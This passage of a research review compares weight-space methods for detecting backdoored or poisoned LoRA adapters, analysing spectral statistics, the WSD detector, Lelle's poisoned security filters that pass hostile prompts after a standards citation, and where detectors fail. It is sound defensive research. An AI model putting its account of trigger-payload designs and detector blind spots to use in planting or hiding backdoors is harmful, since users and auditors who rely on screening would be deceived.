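The best-controlled measurements of ΔW itself come from Altaf, who fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on different kinds of clean text. Altaf used the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens for instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled. As a pure-noise baseline, Altaf also measured the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

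The table gives stable rank and effective rank as fractions of the largest possible rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices. Energy is the sum of the squared singular values.

| Model | Training data | Stable rank | Effective rank | Energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instructions | 0.097 | 0.816 | 4.2% |
| | Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.810 | 4.0% |
| | Python code | 0.094 | 0.817 | 3.8% |
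| | Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.745 | 9.0% |
| | None (noise) | 0.436 | 0.928 | 0.6% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Instructions | 0.025 | 0.755 | 8.3% |
| | Wikipedia | 0.020 | 0.744 | 9.6% |
| | Python code | 0.034 | 0.751 | 5.5% |
| | Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.009 | 0.629 | 21.0% |
| | None (noise) | 0.354 | 0.908 | 0.5% |

A clean delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. For the Qwen model trained on instructions, the delta's effective rank is only 12% below that of noise, while its stable rank is 78% below. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of published models with up to 8 billion weights, where the delta's stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

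The scrambled text fits least well with the theory that a narrow rule leaves a concentrated delta. A model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs, but training on it produced the most concentrated deltas in both models. Altaf tested whether this was because the strongest directions push the model towards common tokens, but the deltas from instructions and code did this too.

Different kinds of ordinary data can also leave small, repeatable differences in the spectrum. In SmolLM2, the stable rank ranged from 0.020 for Wikipedia to 0.034 for code, and repeating a run with a new seed and a new sample of the same data changed it by at most 0.0003. A detector could mistake a difference between datasets for a sign of a backdoor. Altaf repeated each run only once, so the variation between seeds is uncertain.

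The stable rank also varies with the type of matrix. In the Qwen model trained on instructions, it was about 29 for the query matrices and 125 for the MLP's down matrices, although both have a maximum rank of 896.

Fine-tuned models can behave clearly differently even when the spectra of their weight changes are almost the same. Altaf trained the Qwen instruction model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a control run, Altaf swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, so that there was no overall preference to learn. The real training made the model favour the better answer in 65% of new pairs, against 51% for the control. The two deltas had stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055, and their leading directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two real runs with different seeds (0.28).

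Rounding errors and subtracting the wrong base model can both distort such measurements. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away small changes. In Altaf's first experiments, this rounding left 77% to 98% of the weights unchanged, and the measured delta was an artefact. The published base of OLMo 2 1B was also not the parent of the published instruction-tuned version, but the difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the true delta's 0.080. Altaf caught the mistake by computing the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which was zero.

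### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours those that earn a high reward. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using rank-16 LoRA adapters on eight models. The mathematics questions, batch size and optimizer settings were the same for both methods. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

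Liu and colleagues found that the effective rank of ΔW fell during GRPO training at all four learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. During supervised training, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but started to rise after about 25 steps at the two rates in between. They compute effective rank from squared singular values, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

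To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time. Training a model only on its own correct answers gave the same pattern as supervised training. When they also subtracted the average reward of each group, the effective rank fell at every learning rate, as it did under GRPO. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. In it, consistent gradients strengthen directions that already respond strongly, in proportion to the learning rate, while noise in the gradients spreads the update over more directions, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than it weakens the concentration.

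Clean reinforcement learning can also produce the isolated spike that an auditor might look for in a backdoored model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports one notably large singular value in the weight changes, followed by a rapid drop and then a slow, almost linear decline. The paper interprets the leading direction as a switch that activates reasoning, though this direction doesn't contain most of the energy. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning updates as low-rank, and suggests that training on the model's own answers concentrates the changes on a few important tokens.

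Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, they found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, but the updates had nearly full rank. Both can be correct, because rank counts directions regardless of their size, so a spike hardly affects it. Rounding may also inflate the rank. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero and only 3% of its singular values were larger than rounding alone could explain.

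Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often change a model's weights by very different amounts. Qi and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, its update is only 0.004 to 0.17 times as large as the combined change from both stages. This may reflect the order of the stages more than the method. In one case, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model separately with each method from the same starting point, and the two updates were nearly identical in size and direction.

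### Training settings change the shape as well as the size

The LoRA scaling constant α chosen before training can change how concentrated the delta's spectrum is, although multiplying a finished delta by a constant doesn't. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-768 adapters on MultiNLI. With α set to twice the adapter rank, the effective rank of ΔW appeared to stay above 100. With α fixed at 8, it was consistently below 50. Full fine-tuning gave an effective rank of more than 400.

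Longer training doesn't always make a delta more concentrated. Altaf's code runs took far fewer optimizer steps than the instruction runs, because Python files are long. When Altaf trained on more code to match the instruction runs' step count, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114 in Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 in SmolLM2.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows how a detector can mistake a training method for a harmful change. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The healthy ones came from supervised fine-tuning, and most of the harmful ones came from DPO with the preferences reversed. A classifier that used the size, shape and directions of the weight changes separated the two groups perfectly, but the groups also differed in training method.

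Paul also made a fairer comparison between DPO adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences and DPO adapters trained on reversed helpfulness preferences. The norms grew with the number of training steps but didn't distinguish the two groups. Measures of the spectrum's shape separated them perfectly in a pilot with six adapters, and the full classifier did the same in the main experiment. This is evidence that the spectrum can reflect what a model learned, but the main test used only five adapters, and all the DPO adapters shared one random seed.

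The classifier then failed on adapters that Paul had built without training, by writing a direction from the model's activations into the weights. It scored every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, even though the untrained adapters were effectively rank one.

### One direction can carry a behaviour without a trigger

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. In 2025, researchers released small test cases of this effect, known as model organisms, including one that needs only a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, uses the same design, training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice while keeping Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct frozen.

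The delta of a rank-1 adapter has only one singular direction, so its concentration, effective rank and stable rank are all exactly 1. These values are the same for a rank-1 adapter with a backdoor, one that gives bad advice without a trigger, and the harmless ones that Hu and colleagues trained to write database queries.

A fixed threshold would be just as unreliable at higher ranks. A rule that flagged every model with an average stable rank below 5% of the maximum would flag all of Altaf's SmolLM2 fine-tunes but only one of the Qwen fine-tunes (the one trained on scrambled text), even though none of these models has a backdoor.

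Low rank or a dominant direction therefore can't identify a backdoor by itself. A detector has to find a difference between the suspect model and clean models with the same base, training method, adapter rank and training settings. The clean models' data must also be similar enough to the suspect model's that poisoning is the most likely explanation for the difference.

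## Can spectral statistics tell poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that separated poisoned adapters from clean ones without error on three base models. It uses only the singular values and kurtosis of the weight changes. Pitzalis and colleagues call it weight-space detection (WSD). WSD learns how clean and poisoned adapters differ for a particular base model, with the layer and adapter rank held constant, rather than applying one fixed cut-off to every model. However, the benchmark is easier than screening a public repository would be.

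### How the detector works

WSD computes five statistics of ΔW for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which gives 20 numbers per adapter. The statistics are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries. Only the first two change when the update is rescaled.

The 20 numbers have very different scales, so the detector first standardises each one. It subtracts an average μᵢ and divides by a standard deviation sᵢ, both taken from a collection of labelled adapters. Logistic regression then combines them into one score:

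score = b + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ

probability of poisoning = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Training sets the constant b and the 20 weights wᵢ so that poisoned adapters get high probabilities and clean ones get low probabilities. Each weight can be positive or negative, so the detector can be fitted whether backdoors make an update more concentrated or less.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, open models with roughly two to three billion weights each. For each model, they calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The adapters' ordinary tasks were following instructions, reasoning, answering questions, writing code and classifying text. Each poisoned adapter had one of two triggers, and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of its training data.

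The researchers chose the threshold using a validation subset of the calibration adapters, where a visible gap separated the clean scores from the poisoned ones. All three detectors then classified every test adapter correctly, 300 in total.

### From 97% to 100%

These results come from a revised version of the study. The first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

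The 97% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 80% on a collection of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the figure refers to all 500 adapters, the early detector made about 15 errors. With a false alarm rate below 2%, it flagged at most seven clean adapters, so it missed at least eight of the poisoned ones.

The revised detector's main technical change is to analyze the four attention matrices separately. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, the first version combined the attention updates of layer 21 and computed five statistics from the result, so a mark in only one matrix could be hidden by the changes to the other three. Such uneven marks are likely, since a trigger should mainly affect the matrices that read (query, key and value) and a payload should mainly affect the one that writes (output).

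Paul found a similar benefit from keeping matrices separate in adapters without a trigger. A classifier distinguishing reversed harmlessness training from reversed helpfulness training had an AUC of 0.50 using only the query matrices, 0.83 using only the value matrices, and 1.00 using both. These figures are very uncertain because there were five test adapters, but they illustrate how one matrix can contain information that another lacks.

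For the revision, the researchers also tested three model families instead of one, and they kept the 100 test adapters for each model separate from the 500 used for calibration. It isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement from 97% to 100% came from the 20 statistics and how much from the new adapters. Running both detectors on the same test adapters would settle this.

### Which statistics carry the signal?

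Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tested each statistic on its own. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis separated poisoned adapters from clean ones better than the measures of size did. Lelle studied adapters with a different design and found the opposite, a difference in size rather than concentration.

No single statistic was best on all three base models. The best statistic for each model had a mean AUC of 0.98 on one, but only 0.83 and 0.82 on the other two. The researchers therefore kept all 20 numbers, even though a smaller set would take less compute.

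The high AUCs for concentration and entropy show that poisoned spectra have a different shape from clean ones. They don't show that backdoors make updates more concentrated, because the researchers count a difference either way. So they don't by themselves confirm the theory that poisoned examples add up to one dominant direction.

Statistics with AUCs of about 0.8 can combine into a perfect detector. Suppose the clean and poisoned values of a statistic both follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.83 then means that the two averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would classify only 75% of adapters correctly. Combining 20 independent statistics of this quality would separate the averages by 1.35 × √20, or about 6.0 standard deviations, and a halfway threshold would then classify 99.9% of adapters correctly.

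The real statistics are far from independent. Concentration and entropy, for example, both summarize the same few singular values. But related statistics can also help by cancelling effects unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose longer training raises both the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, while a backdoor raises mainly the largest singular value. The regression can give the largest singular value a positive weight and the Frobenius norm a negative one, which mostly cancels the effect of longer training but keeps that of the backdoor. A measure of size can therefore be useful in the full detector even if it is a poor detector by itself.

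The researchers also looked for a sign of poisoning shared by all three model families. For each of 2,104 adapters, they averaged each of the five statistics over all the LoRA matrices, then compared the resulting lists. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different ones, so the base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. Across base models, two poisoned adapters or two clean ones were still more alike than a poisoned and a clean one, so poisoning seems to shift the statistics in a partly similar way. But the statistics have a different baseline in each family, and the researchers conclude that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters.

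### Late layers are easier to screen

To choose where to look, the researchers trained adapters at different layers and ranks and measured how well the clean ones could be separated from the poisoned ones. Their score averages four measures: the AUC and accuracy of a small classifier (a probe), the distance between two distributions, and a spectral measure of the weight change. Before averaging, they rescaled each measure so that the worst configuration tested scored 0 and the best scored 1.

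| Layer | Adapter rank | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |

The layer mattered much more than the rank, and the late layers did best on all four measures. This is plausibly because late layers are closer to the model's output, so a change there can more directly make particular words more likely.

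The rescaling makes the scores hard to interpret in absolute terms. The score of 0.79, for example, is not a detection rate. Layer 9's score of 0.07 means that it was close to the worst configuration on most measures, but a detector might still work there.

The researchers chose layer 21 and rank 16, which was close to the best case in their sweep. In practice, the person who trains an adapter decides which layers to change, and an auditor has to work with whatever adapter they are given.

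### The payload word in the leading direction

The most direct evidence that the spectrum contains the backdoor comes from a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-3B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found u₁, the leading output direction of the update to layer 21's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Comparing u₁ with the same vectors gives a list of the tokens it promotes most.

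The payload in these adapters was the word "HACKED". The researchers recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family among the top 20 tokens, or 21 if there was none.

| Poisoned share of training data | Mean position of the first "HACK" token | Adapters with such a token in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 21.0 | none |
| 1% | 20.35 | at least 3% |
| 3% | 9.59 | at least 57% |
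| 5% | 4.75 | at least 81% |

The last column follows from the means. An adapter lowers the mean most when its "HACK" token ranks first, 20 places below 21. A mean of 4.75 is 16.25 places below 21, so at least 16.25/20, or 81%, of the adapters must have had a "HACK" token in the top 20. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a particular family of words would almost never reach the top 20 by chance.

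The outer-product argument predicts this pattern for a fixed payload. The pattern is also hard to explain as an accident of how the researchers assembled their collection, because the word moves up the list as the amount of poison grows.

At 1% poisoning, however, the payload was usually absent from the top of the list. WSD still classified every poisoned test adapter correctly, so for weak poisoning it must rely on something other than a leading direction that reveals the payload. This could be a weaker direction in the same matrix, a change in one of the other three matrices, or a difference between the two groups of adapters unrelated to the backdoor.

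Some of the lightly poisoned adapters may not have had a working backdoor either. When Lelle poisoned five examples in a filter's training data, slightly under 1%, the trigger worked on none of the 60 test prompts. But the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share, so 1% of a large dataset may be enough. An evaluator who wants to know whether WSD detects backdoors rather than traces of poisoned data should also report how often each adapter's trigger works.

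### How hard is the benchmark?

The adapters in this study change only one layer, and WSD examines that layer's four attention matrices, so the whole backdoor has to be in the matrices it examines. Many adapters spread their changes more widely. Paul's adapters change 56 matrices and Lelle's change 196, including MLP matrices, which WSD never examines. If such an adapter spreads the changes that produce the payload across many layers, layer 21 may contain only a small part of them, or none.

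This could be one reason why the first version of WSD did so badly when Pitzalis and colleagues tested it on adapters that change the query and value matrices throughout the model. Its average AUC was 0.479, but this was on attacks it hadn't been trained on, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the layers.

The perfect score also depends on how similar the clean and poisoned adapters are in other respects, because ordinary differences in training change the spectrum too. When Paul compared four groups of trigger-free adapters in pairs, a logistic regression on their spectral features separated all six pairs perfectly.

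The data alone can produce such a difference. In a separate analysis of the full weight changes, restricted to adapters trained on preferences, Paul found that the main axis of variation (20.6% of the variance) separated reversed harmlessness from reversed helpfulness and barely correlated with training length. If the poisoned and clean adapters differed in their mix of tasks or settings, WSD could therefore reach 100% by detecting the task or training recipe.

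The variety of tasks in the benchmark makes this less worrying. The first version already drew on eight sources, including instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, school mathematics from GSM8K and programming problems from HumanEval. Clean adapters trained on such different material should vary widely, and WSD has to classify all of them as clean. But this only helps if the poisoned adapters cover the same tasks in similar proportions.

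A stricter test would be to train adapters in pairs, with the same dataset, settings and random seed, and add poisoned examples to only one of each pair. The poisoned adapter would still differ from its partner in two ways, because it would have been trained on both the trigger and the payload. Matched controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which are trained to give normal answers to prompts containing the trigger, would separate the effects of the two. WSD's clean adapters were trained on ordinary datasets without triggered prompts, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the detector responds to a backdoor or to an unusual phrase that recurs in the training data.

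The payload, "HACKED", is also about as narrow as a payload can be. WSD's success with it is therefore weak evidence that WSD would catch broader backdoors like the whale model's, where the poisoned examples have much less in common.

### How many false alarms would a repository see?

WSD is fast enough for large-scale screening. Pitzalis and colleagues needed 1.45 minutes to extract the features and train the first version, compared with 30.7 minutes for their own detector. The number of clean adapters it would flag is harder to estimate.

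For each base model, the detector flagged none of the 50 clean test adapters. If its true false positive rate is p, and the test adapters are independent of each other, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 50 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the test is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false positive rate from zero to 5.8%. At the upper end, WSD would flag about 5,800 adapters in a repository of 100,000 clean ones. If the repository also held 100 poisoned adapters and WSD caught them all, only about one in 59 flagged adapters would be poisoned.

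Assuming that the three detectors have the same false positive rate gives a tighter upper limit of 2.0%, based on no false alarms in 150 clean adapters. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

The same calculation applies to missed backdoors. Catching all 50 poisoned adapters is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5.8%, and the uncertainty is larger for each kind of backdoor. If the 50 were spread evenly over two triggers and three levels of poisoning, there would be about eight of each kind, and catching all eight is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%.

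These limits account only for sampling error and assume that the adapters in the repository resemble those in the test. Real repositories contain adapters that many people trained with different ranks, layers, learning rates and data, all of which can change the spectrum. The actual false positive rate could therefore be well above 5.8%.

Even a false positive rate of 5.8% could be acceptable if WSD were only the first stage of an audit. It would clear about 94% of the clean adapters, taking seconds or less for each, and the auditor could run slower tests on the adapters it flagged. Missed backdoors matter more than false alarms in a first stage, because an adapter that passes gets no further tests.

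## Is the difference one of concentration or of size?

WSD's results suggest that poisoned and clean updates differ in concentration, while Lelle's suggest that they differ in size. Lelle found that poisoned updates were slightly larger than clean ones, but that their largest singular value was no more dominant. Both findings could be correct, because the two sets of adapters differ in many ways that affect the spectrum.

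### Thirty-four nearly identical filters

Lelle's adapters are the security filters that let hostile prompts through when a citation of an internet standard precedes them. Each is a rank-16 adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and changes all 196 of the model's attention and MLP matrices. Thirty adapters are poisoned and four are clean. The poisoned ones were trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three adapters for each number. Adapters of the same kind differ in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of prompts to poison.

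All 34 adapters were trained on the same 546 ordinary examples, with the same settings and for 200 steps. A detector therefore can't succeed here by recognising a different task or training recipe, as it could on WSD's benchmark.

For every matrix, Lelle computed the norm of the update (adjusted for the number of entries), its spectral entropy, its participation ratio (another count of the directions in use) and the relative sizes of B and A. Summarising such measures over groups of matrices gave 19 candidate statistics. These are the AUCs of the most relevant ones:

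| Statistic | AUC | In poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms across all matrices | 1.000 | Higher |
| Mean MLP norm | 0.992 | Higher |
| Mean attention norm divided by mean MLP norm | 0.992 | Lower |
| Mean norm, all matrices | 0.983 | Higher |
| Mean MLP entropy | 0.917 | Lower |
| Mean attention norm | 0.900 | Higher |
| Mean entropy, all matrices | 0.808 | Lower |
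| Mean participation ratio, all matrices | 0.775 | Lower |
| Measures of how far the top singular value stands out | 0.52 to 0.64 | Mixed |

The best statistic is the standard deviation of the norms, which measures how unevenly the adapter distributes its changes over the 196 matrices. Based on these results, Lelle calls the hypothesis of a dominant singular direction "decisively rejected".

### Lower entropy without a dominant direction

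That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. Spectral entropy also measures concentration, and in the MLP matrices it was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts. An AUC of 0.917 means that the poisoned adapter had the lower entropy in 110 of the 120 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter.

The AUCs are imprecise because there are only four clean adapters. If poisoning had no effect, they would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The entropy result is 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5, which is suggestive but not conclusive, since entropy is one of 19 statistics. Entropy was also lower in poisoned adapters on the two other base models that Lelle tested, though less clearly. The AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64 for the top singular value are also compatible with a moderate difference.

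Entropy can fall even when the top singular value's share of the total stays the same. An update with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a concentration of 0.40 and an entropy of 1.28. With singular values 4, 4, 1.5 and 0.5, the concentration is still 0.40, but the entropy is 1.17 because the top two directions make up a larger share of the update. A backdoor could produce this pattern by strengthening several directions, or a single direction other than the strongest.

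A dominant direction in only a few matrices would also barely change these averages. If a backdoor raised the concentration by 0.05 in ten of the 196 matrices, the average would rise by less than 0.003. So Lelle's data count against a dominant direction throughout the adapter, but not against one in a few matrices or an update that is slightly more concentrated overall.

### A perfect score with a narrow margin

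The spread of norms separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones perfectly but narrowly. It ranged from 102.4 to 105.2 millionths in the clean adapters and from 106.2 to 111.9 millionths in the poisoned ones. The gap of 1.0 millionths between the groups is about a third of the clean range. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times the clean adapters' internal spread, which doesn't match these figures.

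The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the labels were assigned at random, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest of the 34 values in only one of about 46,000 arrangements. Perfect separation by chance would be surprising even among 19 statistics.

The threshold is much less certain. Lelle flags any adapter whose value exceeds the highest of four clean adapters. Even a fifth clean adapter trained with exactly the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, so the rule's expected false positive rate is 20%. Clean adapters trained for longer or on other data could differ by far more than 1%.

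It's also unclear whether the statistic detects backdoors or only poisoned data. Lelle measured a few filters outside the main collection:

| Poisoned examples | Spread of norms (millionths) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 110.1 | 0% |
| 10 | 111.3 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 111.1 | 100% |

All four exceed the clean maximum of 105.2, although the trigger worked in only one. The filter with ten poisoned examples had a slightly higher value than the one with 25, so the statistic doesn't track the strength of the backdoor. Lelle regards early detection as an advantage, since weight changes can reveal poisoning before the behaviour is reliable. But an auditor looking for working backdoors would count the first three as false alarms.

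The poisoned examples may raise the norms by making the task harder. Each one repeats a training prompt with the opposite label, so the filter has to learn an exception, which may require larger weights. Ordinary labelling mistakes also create exceptions, so a clean but carelessly labelled dataset might raise the norms in the same way. Researchers could test this by training filters on the same number of mislabelled prompts without a trigger, alongside matched controls in which the triggered prompts have the correct label.

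If the result holds up, it would be useful. The statistic takes less than a second per adapter to compute on an ordinary processor. It also flagged six weakly backdoored filters that Lelle's behavioural test missed when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger.

### Where the extra size is

The poisoned adapters' updates had larger norms, and the difference was greater in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks. On average, the norms were larger by 2.9% in the gate matrices, 2.6% in the up matrices, 1.9% in the down matrices, and 0.4% to 1.4% in the four kinds of attention matrix.

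These figures imply that the mean norm rose by about 1.7% and the spread of norms by about 4.4%. Uniform growth would have raised both by the same percentage, so the growth was uneven. The gate matrices had the largest updates in clean adapters, and their updates also grew the most. This is also a form of concentration, but across matrices rather than across directions within one matrix.

A matrix can grow without the backdoor depending on it. Lelle tested for this dependence with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded from another model. Lelle ran the clean filter on 30 hostile prompts containing the trigger and recorded the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers, then ran the poisoned filter on the same prompts with the recorded outputs in place of its own. If the backdoor depends on the replaced outputs, it should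 stop working.

Without patching, the backdoor worked on 22 of the 30 prompts. Lelle then tried all 25 possible groups of four neighbouring layers for three kinds of matrix:

| Patched matrix | Growth in norm | Fewest successful attacks (of 30) | Layers with that result | Groups that cut attack success below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down | 1.9% | 1 | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| MLP gate | 2.9% | 3 | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
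| Attention value | 0.4% | 14 | 20–23 | None |

Patching the down matrices had the strongest effect, although the gate matrices had grown more. Lelle therefore dropped an earlier hypothesis that the backdoor works mainly through the gate matrices.

However, the result doesn't show that the weight changes in the down matrices matter most. The down matrix is the last step of the MLP block, so replacing its output removes the effect of every change in that block, including changes to the gate and up matrices. This replacement would probably have the strongest effect wherever in the block the backdoor was. A more direct test would undo the weight changes in one kind of matrix at a time.

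The experiment shows that this backdoor depended heavily on the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers. The attention value matrices mattered less, but patching them in the most sensitive layers still reduced successful attacks from 22 to 14, so they may have contributed. Lelle compared only one poisoned filter with one clean one, and didn't patch the up matrices or the other attention matrices.

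### Other ranks and base models

Lelle repeated the measurements at two other adapter ranks and on two other base models. The statistic that worked best on the original filters remained reliable at the other ranks but not on the other models.

| | Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean / poisoned adapters | 3 / 3 | 4 / 30 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 19 |
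| AUC, spread of norms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.645 |
| AUC, mean norm | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.684 |
| AUC, mean MLP norm | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.697 |
| AUC, attention norm / MLP norm | 0.778 | 0.992 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.526 |
| AUC, mean entropy | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.658 |

The spread of norms separated the clean and poisoned adapters at every rank, but the rank-16 threshold of 105.2 millionths didn't work at other ranks. The spread was between 77.5 and 85.5 millionths for all rank-8 adapters and between 125.5 and 134.3 millionths for all rank-32 adapters, so that threshold would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and can easily fix this by using a separate set of clean adapters to set the threshold for each rank.

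The auditor also has to treat the constant α/r consistently. Lelle kept α at 16, so α/r fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. The formula in the study suggests that the norms are those of BA without this constant. If so, including it would reverse the order and give rank 8 the largest values.

The contrast between MLP and attention matrices almost disappeared at rank 32, where both grew by about 1.9% on average, so it may depend on the training setup.

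On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of norms barely distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones, and it tended to be slightly lower in the poisoned ones. The mean norm separated the groups perfectly, with a gap of 1.1% between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one. But with only three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. The rank results are more convincing, despite equally small groups, because the statistic had already been chosen from the results on the rank-16 adapters.

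Lelle suggests that the best statistic may depend on how broadly the backdoor generalises. The Qwen filter responded mainly to citations from the same series of standards, while the Llama filter responded to almost any prompt starting with the token "per". A narrow trigger might change a few matrices strongly, and a broad one might change all of them a little. This is only a hypothesis, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't use it to choose a statistic.

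On the larger Qwen model, Qwen 2.5 7B, none of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The best one, the mean MLP norm, detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones. Yet with 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts, compared with 31% on the smaller model.

The random seed affected the spread of norms more than the poison did. At every amount of poison tested, including none, the spread was between 57.3 and 60.0 millionths with seed 1 and between 62.3 and 64.2 with seed 42. On average, poisoning raised the spread by 0.5, while the standard deviation among clean adapters was 2.1. On the smaller model, poisoning raised the spread by 4.6, and the standard deviation among clean adapters was 1.1.

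In the 7B adapters with at least 15 poisoned examples, the up matrices grew most, by 1.6%. Part of this apparent growth may come from the seed, because five of these seven adapters used seed 42, which gave the highest spreads.

An auditor can't easily correct for this, because the publisher's seed is usually unknown and repeating the training would also require the original data. Lelle proposes measuring each adapter against a baseline of clean adapters trained with several seeds. Subtracting the same baseline from a single statistic wouldn't change the adapters' order, so the AUC would stay the same. The proposal could help only if the detector combined several measurements, as WSD does.

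### Why WSD's benchmark could give the opposite order

The clearest difference is that WSD's adapters hold the whole backdoor in one layer, whereas Lelle's can spread it over 28. The same backdoor could therefore leave a visible peak in WSD's adapters but only slightly increase many norms in Lelle's.

The payload may matter as much. WSD's benchmark uses "HACKED", which isn't a normal answer to its tasks, so the model has to learn a new output. Lelle's payload, "BENIGN", is one of the filter's two normal answers. The backdoor can therefore strengthen output directions that ordinary examples already train, without adding a new dominant one.

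The clean adapters also differ. WSD's come from many kinds of task, and their norms vary a lot. In a worked example from *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the study's first version, the clean adapters have a mean norm of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1. A 3% increase would be less than a tenth of that standard deviation, which is practically invisible. In Lelle's collection, the clean filters are nearly identical, so a change of that size stands out.

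The worked example in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* contains an error, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The example's poisoned adapter has a largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so its singular values should add up to about 9.2. The paper gives its Frobenius norm as 12.3, but a matrix's Frobenius norm cannot exceed the sum of its singular values.

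Finally, the studies compared different statistics. WSD keeps each attention matrix separate, while Lelle summarises over many matrices. Lelle also didn't measure the kurtosis of the entries, which had the largest weight in the first WSD detector (0.45, compared with 0.35 for concentration and 0.10 for the norm). Kurtosis might have separated Lelle's filters as well.

### How to settle the question

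An easy first step would be to use existing adapters. The detector of Pitzalis and colleagues describes each block of an update with 16 numbers, which include measures of both size and shape. Its overall accuracy can't show which kind matters, but researchers could retrain it once with every update scaled to the same norm, which removes the information about size, and once with only the norms. Pitzalis and colleagues work with PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters, so the comparison wouldn't be limited to four clean ones. The library provides only query and value updates, however, so it can't be used to test the MLP result.

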